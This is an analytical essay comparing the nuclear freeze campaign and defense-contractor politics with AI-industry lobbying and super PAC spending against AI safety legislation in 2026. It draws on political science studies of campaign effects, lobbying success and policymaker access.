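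| Rockwell's price for 100 B-1 bombers, 1981 | $20.5 billion | About $75 billion |
| Advertisements for California's freeze measure, 1982 | $2 million | About $7 million |
| Committee on the Present Danger's budget, 1984 | $300,000 | Just under $1 million |

Advertising for California's statewide vote on the nuclear freeze cost less, in today's money, than the AI industry network spent against Alex Bores in one congressional primary. The PAC contribution limit is still $5,000, so inflation has cut its value by about 85 percent.

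### What the freeze achieved

Wittner considers the campaign a success. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached the Senate, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, said antiwar groups had influenced his thinking. By the early 1990s, according to Wittner, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and reduced their arsenals.

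Other historians give Reagan most of the credit. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, write that he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar answers that they overlook the domestic pressure on him, and quotes White House memos to show how seriously his staff took it. In one, national security adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge. In another, an aide recommended adopting the movement's language to win over some of its supporters.

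The memos are good evidence that the freeze campaign changed what the administration said, because they show officials planning the change. They are much weaker evidence that it led to the later treaties, which came after the movement had shrunk and Gorbachev, who wanted a deal, had taken power. The freeze never happened, and the MX missile went ahead. The campaign probably made it harder for Reagan to refuse negotiations, but without Gorbachev, those negotiations might have produced very little.

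### Contractors and AI companies compared

| | Contractors in the nuclear era | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main customer | The US government | Businesses and consumers, with some government sales |
| Source of money | Spending that Congress approves | Private sales and investors |
| Who decides what to build | The military, the president and Congress | The company |
| Local jobs | Spread across most states | Concentrated in a few places, with data centers elsewhere |
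| Secrecy | Kept from the public but open to the government buyer | Often kept from the government too |
| Unity | Rivals for contracts that all wanted new weapons | Divided over regulation |
| Company money in federal elections | Banned, though employees could fund a PAC | Allowed through super PACs, unless the company is a federal contractor |

Defense contractors needed Congress to fund their weapons, so Rockwell had to win repeated votes to build its bomber. A frontier AI developer can train and sell a model without congressional approval, and usually benefits when Congress does nothing. The difficulty of passing legislation helped critics of weapons programs and now helps AI companies, except on preemption, where the companies need a new law.

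Contractors therefore focused on particular programs. They wanted the government to choose their plane and keep paying for it, and they didn't have to defend it against consumer safety rules. AI companies mainly resist rules on products they have already decided to make. In this respect, they are more like the chemical companies that attacked *Silent Spring* than like Rockwell.

The government also knew more about the weapons than it knows about AI models. The Air Force specified what it wanted from the B-1 and then tested the plane. An AI developer decides what its model should do, and officials may learn of a dangerous ability only when the company announces it. Safety advocates therefore spend much of their effort using laws like SB 53 to get information that a weapons buyer would have demanded in the contract.

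Local jobs, like those at the B-1's many suppliers, were among the contractors' best sources of political support. AI companies also build data centers in many states, but the November 2026 ballot measures suggest that politicians who welcome a data center may now lose votes.

AI companies can spend more freely on elections than nuclear-era contractors could. Those contractors had company PACs with low contribution limits, whereas today's super PACs accept eight-figure donations. But AI companies also fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic funds a group that wants stricter rules, while no contractor is known to have funded the freeze campaign.

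The closest parallel may be White House pressure on state politicians. Reagan's staff pressed Wisconsin's governor and other leading politicians over the freeze referendum, and Trump's told Utah's Senate leaders to drop HB 286. Wisconsin's voters approved the freeze anyway, while Utah's bill died without a final vote. Legislative leaders can quietly drop a bill under White House pressure, but they can't drop a referendum that is already on the ballot. Opponents of both movements also warned that restraint at home would help a foreign rival, the Soviet Union then and China now. That warning was a stronger argument against a weapons freeze, which directly concerned the military balance, than it is against a law requiring safety reports.

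### Where the difference is narrowing

AI companies are starting to sell more to the military. In November 2026, a *Fortune* headline that ran with Sataua's election report said OpenAI had hired a former Army secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, and called the hire part of a "trend" toward defense projects. Defense contractors in the 1970s also hired former officials.

No frontier developer depends on the Pentagon as the large contractors do. Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War* reports that five of those contractors received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose their military work and still have most of their customers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have been much riskier for a company that sold only to the Pentagon.

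More defense work would bring more AI companies under the ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs, but the ban would have little effect if founders and investors kept giving in their own names. Defense work could also give the companies an ally they mostly lack now, a military service that wants a particular model and asks Congress to protect it. Safety advocates would then have to argue with generals as well as companies, as opponents of the B-1 bomber did. But as a buyer, the Pentagon could also demand tests and information before it paid.

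## How much the resource gap constrains safety advocacy

Technology companies outspend safety advocates by about 9 to 1 on federal lobbying and by much less in congressional elections. They could use that money to defeat the politicians who write safety bills, to deter other legislators from sponsoring such bills, or to shape the details of bills when the public is paying little attention. Political scientists have studied all three effects in other policy areas, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

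### Defeating candidates

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaigns change votes, then added nine studies of door-to-door canvassing. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacted a random group of voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of similar voters it did not contact.

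The table shows the average effects in the 40 earlier experiments, in percentage points of the vote. The range is the 95 percent confidence interval. If it includes zero, the true effect could be zero.

| Type of contact | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
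| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

Late in a general election, a campaign persuades perhaps one in 800 of the people it contacts. The average effect in Kalla and Broockman's own canvassing studies was zero. They think that by then voters have heard most of what they want to know about the candidates, and nearly all of them decide by party label. Earlier contact sometimes persuades voters, but the effect fades before election day. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to follow, so campaigns have more room to persuade them.

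These results apply imperfectly to AI politics. AI groups rely heavily on advertising, but only four of the 29 estimates for late general-election contact come from television or online advertisements, and none of the primary experiments tested television. The researchers also measured the effect of adding a message to a race already full of them, which doesn't show how a candidate with no money would do.

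Still, the AI networks were probably right to spend most of their money in primaries. Alex Bores would have won his if just over 2 percent of voters had switched to him from Micah Lasher. Spending can easily have an effect of that size in a primary, but it can also have none. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, more than the industry network spent against Bores, and she won, according to White. They also spent $4.6 million trying to stop two House candidates in Illinois and Florida, and failed.

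Kalla and Broockman did find an exception in general elections. Campaigns could change votes when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who might care about it. Support for data centers may now be that unpopular in some districts, in which case the exception will help the industry's opponents more than the industry.

### Winning and blocking policy changes

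The largest study of lobbying's results suggests that money matters less than most people assume. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly sampled 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1998 and 2002. They interviewed people on the different sides and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on 58 of the 98 issues.

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time. Both rates are close to the 50 percent expected by chance. According to the summary in Good Authority, companies and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they opposed each other. One reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together, so both sides of a dispute usually had some money. Another is that a strong push by one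 side tended to bring out its opponents.

The researchers found only 19 issues on which one side had far more resources than the other, but on those issues the imbalance seems to have mattered. On seven of them the richer side was defending existing policy, and policy changed on only one. On the other 12 the richer side wanted a change, and it got one on five.

Their statistical model, which holds other factors constant, shows the same pattern. Compared with a relatively weak resource position (the 20th percentile), a strong one (the 80th) raised the chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent for defenders of existing policy and from 17 to 32 percent for groups seeking change. For groups seeking change, that advantage had disappeared after four years.

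Advocates are in the worse position on federal safety rules, since they want a change and have far less money than the companies, whereas on preemption the companies want the change.

The president's position mattered more than money in the 98 cases. When the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. When it pushed for change, the chance that existing policy would survive fell from 88 percent to 29 percent. The Trump administration has resisted binding AI rules and supported preemption. The lack of a federal safety law is consistent with those estimates, but the repeated failure of preemption is surprising.

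The data predate super PACs and the AI industry's current wealth, so the exact odds may be out of date. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to check whether the same sides are still winning.

### Whose preferences become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no independent effect on policy once it accounted for the views of affluent Americans and major interest groups. It examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time when four fifths of affluent Americans favored it, and about 18 percent of the time when only one fifth did.

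Critics objected that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

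The critics weakened the claim that only the rich influence policy, but they did less to weaken another of Gilens and Page's findings, which matters more for AI. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time, so a large majority for AI regulation does not guarantee a law. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports a similar pattern in histories of policymaking. Historians credited interest groups with policy changes nearly as often as they credited legislators and administrators, and gave public opinion a much smaller direct role.

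### Access and the details of bills

Researchers have long struggled to show that donations influence politicians at all. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) says most political scientists doubted it because groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office was told the visitors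 were donors.

Scholars Strategy Network notes that the donors were ordinary people, with no famous names or super PAC gifts among them. Andreessen Horowitz could presumably get a meeting even more easily. But the experiment covered House members of only one party and measured meetings, not votes. A meeting matters mainly because of what may follow, and *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* describes access as a way to get involved in drafting bills and in the committee sessions where members amend them.

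Few people follow that work. Baumgartner and Leech found that the median issue in Washington involved only 15 interest groups, and that the less popular half of all issues attracted under 3 percent of the lobbying. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, argues that business usually wins when the public pays little attention to an issue. Politicians then have little to gain from learning the subject, so they defer to the managers who know it. When voters start to care, politicians have a reason to take their own position, and the managers lose much of their advantage.

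California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit this account well. Both ended up with narrow definitions of an incident, which left the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53. Hardly any voters have an opinion on the definition of a "critical safety incident", but companies' lawyers do. According to Newsday, Leading the Future opposed Bores's original version of the RAISE Act but accepted the modified version that became law.

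Money was only one reason for those details, but companies can keep paying people to argue over definitions after most of the public has lost interest. More of these arguments are coming, at New York's new enforcement office and under the White House accord. A nonprofit with three employees can't follow both closely while working on new bills.

### Why the findings are compatible

Kalla and Broockman found in one study that campaigns have almost no effect in general elections, and in another that donors get special treatment. These findings are compatible because voters and officials are in different positions. A voter in November can rely on a party label and has no reason to care who paid for an advertisement. A member of Congress has to raise money for the next campaign and has time to meet only a few of the people who ask. The member may also fear attack advertisements more than the evidence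 on their effects justifies.

Access is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one, because supporters have to get the bill through committees, two chambers and an executive who may veto it, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature comfortably, but the governor vetoed it.

Elisabeth Gerber found a similar difference in ballot measures in *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of 168 ballot campaigns in eight states. Business groups were good at defeating measures they disliked but had much less success passing their own, while citizen groups did better at passing new laws. Voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no, so an opponent only has to raise doubts. Ballot measures are therefore a promising route for safety advocates in states that allow them, but an expensive one if the industry fights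 them.

### Deterring legislators

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians." Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI. When Meta launched a super PAC for state races in the fall of 2025, one of its leaders said the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future," according to Future Caucus.

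If the message worked, there should be fewer or weaker AI bills than without it. But legislators were already retreating before these groups existed. In May 2025, three months before Leading the Future registered, Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* described how resistance from business groups, governors and Republicans in Washington had led legislators to kill some AI bills and rework others. A bill that lost its strictest provisions in 2026 may have lost them because of that same resistance.

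The number of state AI bills kept rising in 2026, and as of June there was no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue states or withhold money from them, according to Fortune (2026). But the total could have risen even if the number of frontier safety bills fell. The researcher Scott Babwah Brennen told Tech Policy Press that states have been passing many narrow laws, each covering one industry or use of AI, while public attention goes to a few large bills. If a legislator afraid of Leading the Future switched from a frontier safety bill to one on deepfakes, the count would stay the same.

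Some legislators have not been deterred. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House stopped, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and promised to keep working on AI after he won. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios. The 203 state lawmakers who signed June's letter against preemption also opposed the industry publicly. They were defending a wide range of laws, including ones on privacy, housing discrimination and models trained on child abuse material, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). But signing a letter with 202 colleagues is much safer than sponsoring a bill alone, and legislators who have quietly dropped an idea have no reason to tell reporters.

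The best-documented cases of weakened or abandoned bills are in California, New York, Utah and Virginia. In each, the direct pressure came from the governor or the White House. New York was the only one of these states where a super PAC had also begun attacking the bill's sponsor.

### Why proof is difficult

If the threat of political spending keeps legislators from introducing a bill, the bill leaves no record. Kalla and Broockman compare this problem to judging how much guns help robbers by looking only at robberies in which someone fires.

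Donors' choice of recipients can also make their influence look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators already oppose a safety bill. If a company gives money only to those 60, every recipient votes against the bill, and the company looks very influential although it changed no votes. If it instead gives to 10 of the bill's supporters and persuades five, only half of the recipients vote against the bill, compared with two thirds of the other 90 legislators. The money would seem to have backfired, even though it changed five votes.

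The same problem affects any comparison between states where Meta's super PACs spent heavily and states where they did not. Meta probably chose states with strong AI bills or friendly candidates, and those states' laws would have differed from other states' even without the spending. A convincing test would need to assign spending almost at random, as in the CREDO experiment, and super PACs are unlikely to agree to that.

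The evidence so far is consistent with an effect limited to the few legislators who would lead on a frontier safety bill, especially those who hope to run for Congress. It doesn't show that state legislators in general have become afraid to regulate AI.

### What voters think and how much they care

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports surveys in which 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 2 percent too slowly. It also reports that 69 percent expected mostly harmful results if AI became more intelligent than humans. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

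In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank that usually opposes strict regulation, accused Blue Rose of slanting its presentation. It complained that Blue Rose had emphasized a hypothetical question about superhuman AI over a more balanced result, in which 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent were pessimistic. ITIF was right that Blue Rose tested a political advertisement with an extreme forecast, that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. But on another question in the slides, about AI's long-term effect on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic. Opinions of AI evidently depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

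Voters can also be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority, as its rank of 29th among Blue Rose's 39 issues suggests. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) reported a survey that asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words. About a third of Republicans and of Democrats named the economy, foreign policy came second, and AI was not in either party's top three. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in and the fall's votes on data centers, so AI may well rank higher now.

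A low rank doesn't necessarily make an issue politically weak. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* cites the same research as evidence that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Guns and abortion have still influenced many elections because some people vote on them above all else, and organized groups tell those people how each politician has voted. Safety advocates don't yet have a comparable group of voters. Opponents of data centers are closer to having one, but for a different issue.

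The public's main worry about AI is job loss. In the Blue Rose surveys, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. When asked what the government should prioritize, 58 percent chose help for those workers and 20 percent chose incentives for companies to innovate. Blue Rose advised that voters think debates over "policy specifics, timelines, regulation" miss the point. A politician could respond to these voters by proposing a tax on AI profits, without mentioning safety testing.

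### Substitutes for money

Advocates with less money than their opponents can still recruit volunteers. Canvassers are unlikely to change many minds in the last weeks of a general election, but they can get supporters to vote, and personal contact does work in ballot campaigns. Volunteers also give a legislator evidence that constituents care. But having more members did not make groups more successful in the 98-issue study, and safety groups have few members.

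Of all the resources that Baumgartner and colleagues measured for whole coalitions, only allies in government had a statistically significant link with success. The useful allies held middle-ranking positions, as committee leaders or senior department officials. Citizen groups had slightly more allies than companies did among rank-and-file members of Congress, but fewer than half as many among party leaders and in the White House. Safety advocates are in much the same position, since Scott Wiener, whom they helped elect, will be a freshman in Congress.

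Allies outside government can supply what advocates lack. In one of the 98 cases, drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, lobbied together for money to buy medicine for uninsured patients. Each company paid $5,000 toward the campaign and each activist group paid $500. The companies had money and the activists had public sympathy. Congress provided the funding. Anthropic and the parents' groups that support AI bills offer safety advocates a similar combination of money and public sympathy.

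Such coalitions last only as long as their members want the same thing, and opponents can break them up with an exemption that satisfies some members. If parents' groups accept the FRONTIER Act's exception for rules that protect minors, advocates will have to defend state laws on catastrophic risk with fewer allies.

Expertise is the substitute for money that best suits safety groups, because many of their supporters are researchers. An advocate who works on one subject for years becomes the person reporters and congressional staff call. Groups also need to keep working on an issue for a long time, since lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues studied was under way before the study began and continued past its first two years. But that means paying salaries, and AI companies can offer the same researchers far higher pay. The companies also know more about their own models than any outsider does.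 Disclosure laws like SB 53 reduce that advantage only where they require companies to report what outsiders need to know.

Public opinion can overcome a large gap in money, as it did in the local votes on data centers, but it is the hardest resource to control. Advocates can't decide when an accident will put AI in the news, or keep people interested through months of committee amendments. They can have a bill ready for when people are paying attention, and include provisions that don't depend on that attention lasting. Developers' fees pay for the RAISE Act's enforcement office, for example, so it doesn't have to compete for money in every state budget.
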